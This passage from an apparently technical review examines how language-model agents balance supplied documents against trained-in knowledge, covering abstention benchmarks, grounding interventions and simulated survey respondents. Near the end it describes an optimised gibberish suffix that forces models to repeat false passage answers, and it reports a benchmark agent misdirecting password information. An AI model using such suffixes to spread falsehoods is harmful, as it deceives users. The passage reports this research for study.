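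The conflict can also come from the questioner. A journalist might wrongly say, "Your manifesto promises 60,000 homes", and the agent should correct the number. Perez (2026), in *Network-based Spatial Context Retrieval for Open-weight LLMs*, tested this by giving models short factual briefs on neighbourhoods in Chicago, Paris and Hanoi, each with a false premise that the brief refuted. Perez labelled every claim in the replies by source (the brief or training) and by correctness, and repeated each case ten times because a model may resist the premise in one run and accept it in another. Across 16 configurations of open-weight models, resistance depended more on the model's family and generation than on its size, and was partly separate from skill at reading the brief. Neither a correctness score nor a single run captured these differences.

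### When the document lacks the answer

Zhang and colleagues ask each question twice, once with a passage that contains the key information and once with a nearly identical version in which they have removed, blurred or replaced it. The model has to answer correctly the first time and abstain the second. It therefore can't do well by always answering, as it could if every passage contained the answer, or by always abstaining, as it could if none did.

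Take an invented case. A builder writes 100 questions about the Harbour Party, each with one manifesto that contains the answer and one that does not. The agent answers 95% correctly when it can and abstains on 60% when it should. If the two results are independent, it gets

$$0.95 \times 0.60 = 0.57$$

or 57% of the pairs right. Even without independence the figure must lie between 55% and 60%, because at most 5 pairs fail on the answering side and exactly 40 fail on the abstaining side. Averaging the two separate scores would give 77.5% and make the agent look much more dependable than it is.

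Zhang and colleagues tested 39 open-weight models on 3,344 pairs, instructing them to use only the passage and to write "I don't know" if it was insufficient. Thirty-five of the models answered when the evidence was missing substantially more often than they abstained when it was present. The table gives averages over the benchmark's four parts.

| Model | Correct answers with the passage | Abstentions without it | Both right |
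|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, reasoning on | 78.4% | 82.7% | 64.4% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 76.5% | 77.0% | 57.6% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, reasoning off | 78.5% | 72.2% | 55.2% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, reasoning on | 81.4% | 43.4% | 33.8% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 37.9% | 87.8% | 32.4% |

Qwen3.5-9B performed best of the models tested. Olmo-3-7B abstains too readily, the opposite fault from most models.

The two rows for Qwen3.6-27B are perhaps the most useful to a builder. Letting the model write out its reasoning before replying improved its answers slightly but cut its abstentions from 72.2% to 43.4%. Of the 12 Qwen models that Zhang and colleagues tested both ways, ten answered without evidence more often with reasoning on, and Qwen3.5-9B was one of the two exceptions. A reasoning mode therefore doesn't necessarily make an agent more careful about gaps in the evidence.

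Zhang and colleagues suggest that training is partly to blame because it often penalises appropriate abstention, as Kalai and colleagues argued benchmarks do. Every model sometimes answered correctly from trained-in knowledge after the evidence was removed, and in most families the larger models did so more often. A general user might welcome such an answer, but in a simulation it is unsupported, like the treasurer's unpublished estimate.

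Pairing answerable and unanswerable questions can also reveal whether a model abstains because of a question's type rather than because it lacks an answer. Zhang and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on answerable questions that required combining several facts and unanswerable questions that required only one. The model apparently learned to recognise the type. It then answered 63% of the unanswerable questions that needed several facts and abstained on 62% of the answerable ones that needed one. A builder who tests abstention only with strange or obviously irrelevant questions could be misled in the same way, because the agent may have learned to recognise such questions and still make up a missing budget figure when an ordinary question calls for one.

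### When the evidence changes after training

When a model already tends to give the answer found in a document, a correct reply does not show whether it used the document. Testers can check by changing the document. If they change the manifesto's figure from 40,000 homes to 30,000, an agent that relies on the document should answer 30,000, while one that would have said 40,000 anyway will not change its answer.

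Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Better Answers, Weaker Evidence Control*, applied this test before and after on-policy distillation. In this common kind of training, a small "student" model writes its own answers, and a larger "teacher" model guides it token by token towards what the teacher would have written. The student was Qwen3-4B, and the questions came from QASPER, a collection of questions about research papers. For each test question, the researchers changed the one passage that settles the answer, updated any other mentions of it and left the rest of the paper unchanged.

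They call the failure evidence bypass. With $a$ as the answer that the original document supports,

$$\text{bypass} = P(\text{answers } a \text{ from the edited document} \mid \text{answers } a \text{ from the original})$$

Distillation raised the student's accuracy on the original papers from 49.0% to 52.4%, which an ordinary benchmark would have recorded as an improvement. On the edited papers, accuracy fell from 44.5% to 39.2%. Bypass, the share of questions answered correctly on the original paper that the student answered the same way on the edited one, rose from 20.1% to 35.8%. Those two percentages cover different sets of questions, but multiplying each by the matching accuracy on the original papers expresses bypass as a share of all questions, which rose from about 10% to about 19%.

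Xu and colleagues also paraphrased the papers without altering the meaning, and nearly all of the gain in accuracy remained. Irrelevant insertions did little harm. When they deleted the necessary evidence, correct abstentions fell from 22.0% before distillation to 14.4% after it. The source also supported a smaller share of the relevant claims in the replies, down from 69.8% to 57.0%. Bypass increased most on questions where the student had already leaned towards the original answer without seeing any document.

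The same pattern appeared, more weakly, on a second set of questions. The result shows that rising accuracy on unaltered documents is poor evidence of grounding. Other distilled models may keep to their documents better, because the ones tested were small and a different training signal can undo part of the damage. A builder can run a simple version of the test by changing a few numbers in the manifesto, asking the same questions again and counting the answers that stay the same.

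### When the context is a record of events

An agent can contradict its instructions, its record of earlier actions or the latest observation, as well as a document. *MIRAGE-Bench* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) collects moments when this tends to happen. The researchers ran agents in simulated offices, websites and software projects, stopped each run just before a likely error and saved the whole prompt. Each model then produced the next action from the same saved prompt, which removes the variation between runs.

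In one case an agent had to send two colleagues messages about their passwords. Its attempt to open the second conversation failed, and the screen still showed the first. The agent assumed the second had opened and sent the second colleague's password information to the first.

A judge model, o4-mini, labelled each action as faithful, incomplete or hallucinated. Among models with complete results, the overall hallucination rate ranged from 29.0% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 44.2% for Llama 3.1 70B. Rates were higher when the goal was impossible, between 41% and 65%, while pop-up advertisements barely distracted most models. All of these models date from 2024 or the first half of 2025, so their rates are a poor guide to those of current models. The rates also do not measure how often an agent errs in normal use, because Zhang, Sun and colleagues selected moments when errors were likely.

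The judge, o4-mini, further limits the comparison. On 160 cases, it agreed with human annotators 75.6% of the time, and with its own earlier verdicts only 82% to 85% of the time when its sampling was randomised. Differences of two or three points between models therefore mean little. The same model also wrote many of the variations used as test cases, which could favour situations it can easily recognise.

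The cases closest to a simulated interview are those in which someone asks the agent a reasonable question that it can't answer from its prompt. In one case, an agent needed a list of participants in a meeting, and a colleague asked which department had organised it. DeepSeek's chat model replied that it was Engineering, although nothing in its prompt supported this. Like the Harbour Party's invented budget, the answer was a small, plausible detail that kept the conversation moving. Gemini 2.5 Flash instead asked the user for the information. In the complete results, the hallucination rate for such questions was between 32% and 50%.

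### When the role should not know

In *Character-LLM*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2023) use the term "character hallucination" for replies that reveal knowledge the role should not have. Their example is someone from ancient Rome who writes Python code when asked.

Shao and colleagues trained separate versions of a small model to play nine figures, including Beethoven, Cleopatra and Lord Voldemort. In some training scenes, another character presses the figure about things outside its world, and the figure responds with confusion. The researchers then asked each version more than a hundred questions, some of them in long conversations where ChatGPT played a persistent interviewer. They reported that a small number of these scenes made the models less likely to show knowledge their figures shouldn't have, even on new questions. This is an early result on a 2023 model, and it required training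 on each character, whereas most builders now only write a prompt.

More recent tests measure parts of the same ability. The pairwise benchmark shows that current open-weight models use knowledge from training even when the prompt explicitly forbids it. Jeripity Venkata's results show how much the wording of that prohibition matters. Role instructions are usually vaguer. For example, "You are a Harbour Party candidate in the 2018 campaign" does not mention the coalition deal that later cut the housing programme, so the model has to infer that the candidate cannot know about it.

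A paired test would suit this problem too. The builder could ask about the 25,000 homes twice, once with the agent as a candidate in 2018 and once as a party spokesperson after the deal. Only the spokesperson should know the number. An agent that never gives the number has a gap in its knowledge, and one that gives it both times is ignoring the date it was assigned. This test covers only direct questions. In a long conversation, later knowledge can also affect what the candidate stresses, even if every sentence is accurate. For example, the candidate might sound oddly cautious about a promise that the party would later break.

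Short tests have another drawback for role play because they fix in advance what a good reply looks like. FACTS Grounding excludes creative requests by design, and its judges fail replies that avoid the question. Yet a real candidate asked for costings they don't have might well attack the government instead. FACTS would probably disqualify that reply as evasive. The pairwise benchmark's judge would have to classify it as a correct answer, a wrong answer or "I don't know", although it is none of these. A simulated candidate trained to do well on either test would learn to avoid such replies, even if the party's real candidates often gave them.

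## How the document and trained-in knowledge compete inside the model

An agent with the manifesto in its prompt can still give a figure it learned from old news coverage, because the network adds the contributions of both sources into one running total before it produces a word. In open-weight models, researchers can measure and alter each contribution. Most of this work uses small or old models, so it is better evidence of how the failures arise than of how often current models fail.

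### Copying from the prompt and recalling from the weights

For every token, the network keeps a long list of numbers called the residual stream, and each of its layers adds to that list. A layer has two parts, attention and a feed-forward network (FFN):

$$x_{\text{mid}} = x + \sum_h \text{Attn}_h, \qquad x_{\text{new}} = x_{\text{mid}} + \text{FFN}(x_{\text{mid}})$$

Attention moves information between tokens. Each attention head $h$ gives every earlier token a weight and adds a weighted mixture of their information to the current token's list. Some heads mainly copy, which means they raise the scores of the tokens they attend to. *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* (2026) describes how researchers found a small set of heads that copy from long texts, using tests in which the model has to find one fact among a lot of other material. Suppose a journalist asks how many homes the Harbour Party will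 build, and the reply so far is "We will build". A copying head can put most of its weight on "40,000" in the manifesto, which raises that number's score.

The feed-forward part works on one token's list at a time. It compares the list with many stored patterns and, for each match, adds the numbers associated with that pattern to the list. Training set both the patterns and their numbers. If the training data included reports of the coalition deal, the party's name together with "homes" may match a pattern that raises the score of "25,000". After the last layer, the network converts the resulting list into a score for every possible next token, and whichever of the document's number and "25,000" scores higher is more likely to be the output.

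The division of labour is not strict. Jeripity Venkata cites work that found attention heads that mainly fetch trained-in knowledge.

### Where the document's content gets lost

In *ReDeEP*, Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024) studied Llama-2-7B, a 2023 model, as it answered questions and wrote summaries from accurate documents. Human annotators had marked the replies that contradicted the document or went beyond it.

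To measure how much the model used the document, the researchers took the tenth of the document's tokens that each attention head weighted most heavily, averaged the model's internal representations of them, and compared that average with the representation of the token being written. A low similarity score means the reply has drifted from the text the head attended to. Of the model's 1,024 heads, 1,006 had lower average scores in the hallucinated replies than in the sound ones.

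To measure the contribution of trained-in knowledge, they converted the running total into next-token probabilities just before and just after each feed-forward part, and calculated how much the probabilities changed. In the later layers, the probabilities changed more in hallucinated replies than in other replies.

A low document score could mean that the heads attended to the wrong passage, or that they attended to the right one but the network then lost its content. Sun and colleagues used GPT-4o to check the hallucinated replies and found that the heads had attended to the right passage in 77.5% of cases, so losing the content afterwards was the more common fault. They suggest that other heads, which suppress copying, may be responsible, but they did not test this.

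These findings are correlations, so the researchers also altered the components directly. They replaced the attention weights of 32 copying heads with random ones and, separately, multiplied the output of five feed-forward parts by ten. Both changes affected the model's probabilities for correct replies much more than the same changes to neighbouring components. This shows that the chosen components matter for correct replies, although a tenfold boost is far outside normal operation. More direct evidence comes from a program that strengthened the copying heads and weakened the feed-forward parts whenever the two measures indicated a problem. GPT-4o judged the resulting text somewhat more truthful.

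### Copying is easier to trigger than recall

More recent experiments changed which source a model used. In *To Copy or Not to Copy*, Farahani, Penzkofer and Johansson (2026) wrote pairs of sentences containing the same false answer. For a question about which continent Elkhorn Ridge is on (Antarctica), one sentence states that the ridge is in the Americas, and the other mentions the Americas only as a source of garden seeds. The average difference between the model's internal states for the irrelevant and the relevant sentences gives a direction that separates ignoring a passage from using it. Adding a multiple of that direction during generation pushes the model towards recall, and subtracting it pushes the model towards copying.

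A multiple of 3 was enough to produce copying when applied at any of three places in the prompt, and the text stayed fluent. Producing recall took a multiple of 30, which worked only at the tokens of the false answer and made the text noticeably less fluent. At its best setting, the intervention restored the true answer in 66% of cases for Gemma2-2B on one set of questions, where the unaltered model had almost always repeated the false answer.

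This asymmetry is consistent with the finding that current models almost always follow a single false sentence. But the three models tested had only one or two billion parameters, and the effect was weaker in the smallest. The prompt also included instructions to copy an answer if the text contained one and never to say "don't know".

Methods that strengthen copying can make a model give answers that appear in the document but are not supported by it. The sentences used to test induced copying were vague, such as a note that official logs include an entry for some name, and did not answer the question. A model pushed to copy gave the name anyway. Similarly, an agent asked for the cost of the housing programme could take "40,000" from the manifesto and present it as a sum in euros.

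### Answering or abstaining

When the manifesto has no answer, the agent needs to abstain. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of a model that determine whether it abstains. They tested ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama, Ministral and Phi families. Two of their three question sets include text that lacks the needed information, and the third contains questions with no definite answer.

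They divided the possible first tokens of a reply into those that begin an abstention, such as "I don't know", and all the rest. The commit-abstain margin is the difference between the best score in each group:

$$\Delta = z_{\text{best answering token}} - z_{\text{best abstaining token}}$$

A positive margin means the model is about to answer. The margin's sign matched what the model did next in 97.6% of cases. The margin was usually lower for unanswerable questions, so the model carries information about whether it can answer, but the margin was often still positive.

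Because every component adds to the residual stream, the researchers could split the margin into contributions from individual heads and feed-forward parts. They trained an adjustable gate on each component to find which ones mattered, and a median of 5.2% did. Components that favour answering tended to come in earlier layers than those that favour abstaining, which were often too weak to reverse the total.

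Nguyen and colleagues then scaled the outputs of these components rather than the margin itself. Multiplying the abstaining components' outputs by up to 3 cut false answers from 29.6% to 19.7% of unanswerable questions. But it also raised false abstentions from 32.0% to 41.5% of answerable ones, so overall accuracy barely improved.

False answers levelled off well above zero once the abstaining components were scaled up by a factor of 10, and a factor of 1,000 did no better than 100. This is because each layer rescales its input to a standard size, so once one component dominates the total, making it larger doesn't change what the next layer receives. Scaling the answering components to the same extent removed nearly all false abstentions, so the abstaining components seem to be the weaker of the two. However, the labels "answering" and "abstaining" are a simplification, because removing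 the answering components also made models answer more often and made them worse at telling answerable questions from unanswerable ones.

A small classifier trained on the components' contributions worked better than scaling the components. It chose correctly between answering and abstaining 81.4% of the time, compared with 69.2% when using the sign of the margin. False abstentions fell to 12.7%. The published averages imply that false answers fell much less, to about 25%, so most of the improvement came from answering questions that the model had wrongly declined.

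The list of abstaining tokens is also a problem for role-play, because the first word of a reply in character may not show whether the model is abstaining. A simulated candidate who replies "Our manifesto gives no cost for 2019" is abstaining, but a reply that invents a figure could just as easily start with "Our". A builder would need to rebuild the list, and perhaps retrain the classifier, for replies in character.

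### Subtracting the answer the model would give anyway

Other methods leave the components alone and alter the final scores. The best-known is context-aware decoding, which Shi, Han and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Trusting Your Evidence*. At each step the program runs the model twice, once with the document and once without, and combines the scores $z$ of each candidate token $y$:

$$s(y) = (1+a)\,z_{\text{with}}(y) - a\,z_{\text{without}}(y)$$

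The setting $a$ controls the strength, and $a = 0$ gives ordinary generation. Suppose the journalist asks how many homes the party will build, and only two answers are in contention. With $a = 0.5$:

| Answer | Score with manifesto | Score without | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40,000 (manifesto) | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 × 2.0 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 2.75 |
| 25,000 (trained-in) | 2.5 | 3.0 | 1.5 × 2.5 − 0.5 × 3.0 = 2.25 |

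The adjustment raises the probability of the manifesto's answer from $e^{2.0}/(e^{2.0}+e^{2.5})$, or about 38%, to $e^{2.75}/(e^{2.75}+e^{2.25})$, or about 62%. The manifesto had raised the score of 40,000 and lowered the score of 25,000, and the adjustment makes both changes larger.

When researchers had replaced the correct name in a passage with another, LLaMA-30B, an early 2023 model, took its answer from the passage 9.6% of the time without the method and 37.7% of the time with it. Current models start at a much higher rate, so the method has less room to improve it and could lower it further.

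Lee, Park and Lim (2026), in *Two Views, Two Strengths*, measured both effects on six models with up to 14 billion parameters. They point out that removing the document also requires removing the instruction to use it. Their method, factorized contrastive decoding, separates these two changes with two comparison prompts. One keeps the passage but tells the model to ignore it, and the other keeps the instruction but uses a passage from a different question. The method exaggerates each prompt's difference from the ordinary prompt by a separate amount, which takes three runs of the model per token. The table gives the average change from ordinary generation, in points.

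| Method | Passages with a false answer | Passages with the true answer |
|---|---|---|
| Context-aware decoding | +7.8 | −2.1 |
| The same, with strength adapted to the conflict (AdaCAD) | +3.2 | +0.1 |
| Unrelated passage only | +5.8 | −0.3 |
| Reversed instruction only | +5.8 | 0.0 |
| Factorized contrastive decoding | +7.2 | +0.8 |

When the passage contained the true answer, context-aware decoding made 7.1% of the previously correct replies wrong, compared with 3.7% for the factorized method. *No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding* (2026) presents another method meant to prevent such losses. In Lee and colleagues' comparison, that method's average score across the two kinds of passage was 3.8 points below the factorized method's and only about 0.2 points above that of ordinary generation.

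These methods help little when the document does not contain the answer. If the manifesto does not affect the score of an invented cost, the scores with and without it are equal, and the adjusted score is unchanged, since $(1+a)z - az = z$. The methods can still increase abstention if the document's presence makes "I don't know" more likely. On passages without the answer, where the instruction asked for the reply "unknown", the factorized method raised the share of such replies from 44.1% to 50.0%.

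The benchmarks count the passage's false answer as correct, so the gains in the table's middle column mean that the model repeats falsehoods more often. This is useful for simulating a candidate who should repeat the manifesto's mistake about ferry fares, but it is a risk if someone has put the wrong year's manifesto in the prompt.

These methods also require the model's scores for the candidate tokens, so a builder who receives only finished text from a commercial service cannot use them.

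### Training a model to prefer the document

Preference training uses pairs of replies to the same prompt, one marked as better, and adjusts the model's weights to make the better reply more probable. Context-DPO, a method from 2024, teaches a model to follow its context by marking the reply that agrees with the document as better. It needs no second run when the model is in use, but it changes the whole model, and it can teach the model to abstain only if the pairs include questions the document doesn't answer.

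Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SPARK*, train a much smaller part. They freeze the model and add a multiplier to every feed-forward part that scales the part's contribution from zero to twice the normal amount, depending on the text so far. They train the multipliers by reinforcement learning, sampling several replies to each question and favouring the settings that produced replies matching the reference answer.

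On six standard question sets with supplied text, this raised the average score of Qwen3-1.7B from 56.0 to 67.0. Qwen3-8B improved only from 75.1 to 75.9, so the benefit may be slight for large models. Ordinary fine-tuning on the reference answers did nearly as well on both, but it lowered the small model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by 5.1 points, compared with 1.2 for the multipliers. It also reduced the larger model's score for following false passages, in a set it had not trained on, from 27.2 to 12.6, while the multipliers raised it to 28.6.

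Li and colleagues let the multipliers exceed 1 so that the model can draw more on trained-in knowledge when the retrieved text is insufficient. This may harm a simulation when the document does not address a question, because a simulated candidate could fill gaps in the manifesto from news coverage. They did not test whether the model would decline to answer.

### Announcing a penalty for wrong answers

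A builder without access to the weights can still change the prompt. Kalai and colleagues proposed that benchmarks state a penalty for errors, and Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, put such a rule in the prompt. They tell the model that it will get 1 point for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for "I don't know". They also ask it to state its confidence and give it five principles, including to make no assumptions without evidence. A model that maximised its expected points would abstain whenever its confidence was below 70%, but nobody awards the points, so any effect comes from the wording.

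Without a document, GPT-5 mini answered 97% of questions about mostly obscure subjects when asked plainly, and 53.3% of those answers were wrong. With the I-CALM prompt, it answered 56.4% of the questions, and 35.5% of those answers were wrong. The researchers then made it guess wherever it had abstained, and found that it had withheld 64% of its wrong answers and 19% of its correct ones. When simply told to say "I don't know" if uncertain, it withheld 88% of its wrong answers but also 53% of its correct ones. The same instruction made Llama-3-8B abstain almost every time.

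The model evidently does not calculate expected points. In a separate test, raising the penalty from 1 to 100 should have made it answer only when it was over 99% confident, but the share of wrong answers stayed at about 42%. Raising the reward for abstaining had much more effect. Ranking GPT-5 mini's answers by stated confidence and keeping the same number of the most confident ones was simpler and worked slightly better, leaving 32.3% wrong.

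Zong and colleagues used only questions with known answers and no documents, so the effect is unknown when a manifesto doesn't address the question. The prompt's wording would probably need to change, because a model can be highly confident, and right, about the later cut to 25,000 homes, which a candidate in 2018 should not mention. The prompt should therefore define a correct answer as one that the document supports. An agent would then also earn its point for repeating the document's mistakes.

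### Adding text to the document

The instruction to follow a document can also go inside the document, and so can text that is not an instruction. In *Shaping the Document, Not the Model*, Ho, Islam and colleagues (2026) append a 20-token string, mostly gibberish, chosen by a search program. The program starts with a row of x's. It uses the model's weights to shortlist replacements, keeps the version that makes the document's answer most probable, and repeats these two steps 100 times.

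They tested it on three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using only false passages that each model had resisted, such as one stating that the BBC develops macOS. With the added text, the models gave the passage's answer in 88% to 100% of cases, compared with 5% to 37% for context-aware decoding. The success of written instructions depended heavily on their wording. The best wording for each model and set of passages worked in 39% to 99% of cases, and the worst in 13% to 66%. One wording that did fairly well with Llama came last with Gemma.

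To test whether the gibberish worked by encoding the answer, the researchers blanked out the answer in the passage. The models then gave the correct answer in only 12% to 15% of cases, and in at most 5% when the whole passage was missing. When the researchers replaced the answer with a different name, the models usually gave the new name. The gibberish therefore works mainly by making the model use the passage.

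These results don't show that the method helps when the document has gaps. Ho and colleagues did not count abstentions, and in one of their printed examples, the model returned to its trained-in answer once the passage was removed. Every conflicting passage in the study was false, so the model repeated a falsehood each time the method succeeded, and they warn that an attacker could use the method to spread misinformation. They did not test a correct document against an outdated trained-in answer, which is the case a builder would care about most.

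The effect can also fade during a conversation. When asked the same question again, Llama kept to the document's answer only 17% of the time, sometimes correcting itself unprompted. With a written instruction in the same place, it kept to the document's answer 81% of the time. Including the repeated question in the search largely fixed this, but a journalist's follow-up questions are harder to predict. The search also requires access to the model's weights. For most builders, trying several plainly worded instructions on their own model and documents is easier and probably safer.

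## Simulated individuals compared with the real people

To measure how faithfully an agent simulates a real person, researchers have to ask both the same questions and keep the person's answers out of the agent's prompt.

### A thousand interviews and a retest

*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) compared simulations of 1,052 US adults with the real people. The researchers first ran the simulations with GPT-4o, then reran them with Claude Opus 5.5 for a version revised in 2026. The figures below come from the revised version unless GPT-4o is named.

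In the summer of 2024, each participant talked for about two hours with an AI voice interviewer. The interviewer followed the script of an existing research project on American life, covering childhood, work, health, money, politics and religion, and added its own follow-up questions. Participants spoke about 6,500 words on average. They then answered the core questions of the General Social Survey (GSS), a long-running survey of Americans' attitudes and circumstances. They also filled in a personality questionnaire, played five economic games for real money and took part in five psychology experiments. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview.

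To simulate a person, the program put the whole interview transcript into the prompt, added up to four survey questions and told the model to answer exactly as that person would. One other version used the person's ideology, party, race, gender and age, and another used a paragraph the person had written about themselves. Others used the person's answers to other survey questions, either alone or with the interview. No prompt included the survey answers the model had to predict. The researchers also dropped 27 of the 177 GSS questions because the interview covered almost the same thing. Keeping them would have raised the interview version's score by three points.

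| Source of the predicted answer | Exact matches on the other 150 questions |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 35% |
| The sample's commonest answer, for everyone | 59.3% |
| Self-written paragraph | 59.7% |
| Demographics | 60.4% |
| Other survey answers | 69.3% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% |

A demographic profile was barely better than a rule that gives everyone the same answer. The interview added nine points, and the interview and survey answers together closed about 65% of the gap between demographics and people's own consistency:

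$$\frac{72.8 - 60.4}{79.5 - 60.4} = \frac{12.4}{19.1} \approx 0.65$$

The 2024 version's headline figure was more impressive, a "normalised" accuracy of 85%, which is the simulation's accuracy divided by the retest rate. Dividing by the retest rate makes any method look better. Always choosing the most common answer, which uses no information about the individual, scores $59.3/79.5$, or about 75%, and random choice scores 44%. The revised paper instead reports the raw accuracy beside the retest rate, which is easier to interpret.

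The retest rate is a useful benchmark, but a model's accuracy can exceed it. Suppose someone is undecided on a question and says "yes" 70% of the time, independently on each occasion. Their answers on two occasions agree only 58% of the time ($0.7^2 + 0.3^2$), but a model that always predicts "yes" is right 70% of the time.

With both models, simulations grounded in interviews scored about nine points higher than those grounded in demographics. GPT-4o scored 56.2% with demographics and 65.6% with interviews, and Claude Opus 5.5 scored about four points higher on each.

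### Stated, implied and missing answers

To find out how the transcripts helped, Park and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 read the interviews of 200 participants and decide, for each of the 150 questions, whether the person had stated the answer, implied it or done neither. On average, participants had stated the answer to 10.5% of the questions and implied it for another 31%.

Some of the inferences are nearly certain. A participant who said "I've been on disability for about 17 years" presumably has no supervisor at work. Others are much looser, such as inferring a view on the death penalty from someone's description of themselves as very liberal. The transcripts stated or implied the answer to 70% of the questions about facts and behaviour, but to only about a quarter of those about political, social and moral attitudes.

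The other 59% of the questions had no clear basis in the interview. The model still had to choose a listed answer, so it had to rely largely on what it had learned in training about how people tend to answer. Such guesses are often right, because many survey questions have one very common answer. But the interview version also beat the demographic version by five points on these questions, so the transcript helped even when no passage clearly implied the answer. Park and colleagues do not have a full explanation. The model may combine many weak clues, such as a person's town, job and way of talking about family, none of which would justify an answer alone. The model that produced the answers also assigned the labels, and a human reader might draw the line between "implied" and "neither" elsewhere.

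Requiring support from the transcript would reduce fidelity to the real participants here. A model that abstained whenever the transcript neither stated nor implied the answer would have declined more than half of the survey, which the participants did not do. The guesses are useful to a researcher estimating someone's survey answers, but anyone who plans to present the output as that person's views should know that most of the answers have no clear source in what the person said.

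### How much of the person's own text to keep

When Park and colleagues randomly removed 80% of the interview transcript, accuracy on the General Social Survey (GSS) fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. The remaining fifth still provided about three quarters of the gain over demographics. Replacing the transcript with a bullet-point summary gave 68.7%, so a person's exact wording seems to matter little for predicting multiple-choice answers.

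Predicting what someone will say in their own words may require more of what they originally said. *Separating Memory and Workflow Effects in Predicting Individual Answers* (Qin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used user-research interviews with 188 people. A model predicted their replies to 1,768 later questions from what each person had said earlier in the interview, and a judge model scored how well the content of the predictions matched the real replies, from 0 to 1.

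The researchers compared two summaries of about 100 words each. One kept concrete facts, such as a particular purchase, and scored 0.264. The other described only general traits and scored 0.248. Giving the model everything the person had said up to that point, usually about three times as much text, raised the score by 0.025 over the concrete summary.

Length accounts for some of that last difference, so Qin and colleagues also compared texts of equal length for 500 other people. They picked the sentences that shared the most distinctive words with the question and quoted them unchanged. This beat the written summary by 0.013. But quoting the person's most recent sentences did about as well, so it is unclear whether the gain comes from keeping the original wording or from the choice of content.

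Extra processing did not make up for a thin summary. When the model wrote three answers and merged them into one, the score with the concrete summary fell by 0.012. The differences are small, and the scores come from judge models that were not checked against human ratings. The results still favour the simplest method, which is to put the original transcript in the prompt if it fits and ask once.

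### Distortions in simulated groups

Researchers often want to know about a group, and accurate predictions of individuals can still misrepresent the group. If 70 of 100 people would say "yes" and the model predicts "yes" for all 100, it is right 70% of the time but misses all 30 people who would answer differently. Park and colleagues measured eight distortions that earlier studies had reported.

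| Measure | Demographics | Interview and survey answers | Real people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error in average answers, in standard deviations | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0 |
| Spread of answers, relative to people's | 0.70 | 0.87 | 1 |
| Distance between answer distributions, in answer steps | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0 |
| Correlation between pairs of questions | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| Variation explained by one underlying dimension | 43% | 24% | 14% |
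| Correlation of attitudes with ideology | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Size of experimental effects, relative to people's | 8.2 | 4.9 | 1 |
| Hyper-rationality in economic games | 0.042 | 0.043 | 0.013 |

The three rows on correlation and underlying dimensions show that simulated people are too consistent. Real people hold odd mixtures of opinions, but a model that knows only someone's party tends to give them all of that party's positions. Interviews and surveys closed between 46% and 64% of the gap on the first seven measures, but no measure reached the human value.

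The inflated experimental effects could lead psychologists to recruit too few participants. Psychologists use the expected size of an effect to decide how many people to recruit, and the number they need is inversely proportional to the square of that size. An estimate 4.9 times too large therefore leads to a sample about 24 times too small, so a researcher who needed 1,000 people would recruit about 42. The simulations did rank the five experiments' effects in nearly the right order, with a correlation of 0.92, but five experiments are few, and the version based on a self-written paragraph ranked them equally well.

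Grounding did not help with the economic games, such as one in which the player receives $5 and decides how much to give to a stranger. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error over the five games was 0.27 for simulations given demographics and 0.29 for those given interviews and surveys. Predicting the average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28, and the error was 0.21 when people's own retest was used to predict their first choices. The simulated players stayed too close to the choice that earns the most money, which is what "hyper-rationality" means in the table.

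Little in the interviews could have corrected this. No transcript stated how the person would play, and the labelling model found a basis for inferring it in only 5.5% of cases. People can describe themselves as generous without revealing how much they would give an anonymous stranger.

### Training on other people's answers

Park and colleagues also trained an open-weight model, Qwen3.5-27B, on some participants' self-reports and their answers to the target questions, then tested it on the remaining participants. Its accuracy on the GSS rose from 69.0% to 75.2%, the best result in the study, and most of the group distortions shrank further. The same training with only demographics in place of the self-reports reached 62.2%.

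This method requires hundreds of real people to answer the exact questions the simulation will later be asked. Anyone who has those answers already knows roughly how the group responds, so the method is mainly useful for filling in missing individuals. It does not work for a question nobody has answered yet. An ordinary statistical model, built from decision trees using demographics and other survey answers, reached 72.6% with the same kind of training and no language model.

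In the economic games, the trained model made the same choice for nearly everyone and became too generous instead of too selfish. Park and colleagues also warn that this kind of training can make a model worse at tasks outside the training set.

### Questions unlike those in the document

GSS questions about politics, religion and family cover many of the same topics as the life interview. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) tested simulations on more varied questions. Its "digital twins" were language models, each given one real person's answers to more than 500 questions on demographics, personality, reasoning and economic preferences in its prompt.

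The twins came from an earlier project, Twin-2K-500, where they scored 72%, or 88% when divided by the retest rate. That project did not compare them with simpler simulations. For the new study, 1,784 of the real participants took part in at least one of 19 preregistered experiments with 164 outcomes, on subjects such as hiring algorithms, privacy and sharing news. Their twins answered the same questions.

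| Information in the prompt | Accuracy | Correlation with the real people |
|---|---|---|
| None (random answers, no model) | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| None | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Demographics | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Over 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Accuracy here is 1 minus the average distance between the twin's answer and the person's, measured as a share of the scale's range, so random answers score as high as 0.629. The 500 answers did not make the twins significantly more accurate than demographics did.

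They did improve the correlation, which measures whether people who gave higher answers had twins who also gave higher answers. Peng and colleagues explain how the two measures can diverge. Suppose two people rate their lack of control over life at 2 and 4. If both twins answer 3, each is one point off and the answers don't distinguish between the two people. If the twins answer 3 and 5, each is still one point off, but they put the two people in the right order. Even so, a correlation of about 0.2 is weak.

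Park and colleagues report a correlation of 0.86 for personality, calculated within each person across five traits. Most people rate themselves as more agreeable than neurotic, so a model can get a high correlation without distinguishing one person from another. Their version based on demographics had a correlation of 0.73, even though its average error was about the same as predicting the sample average for everyone.

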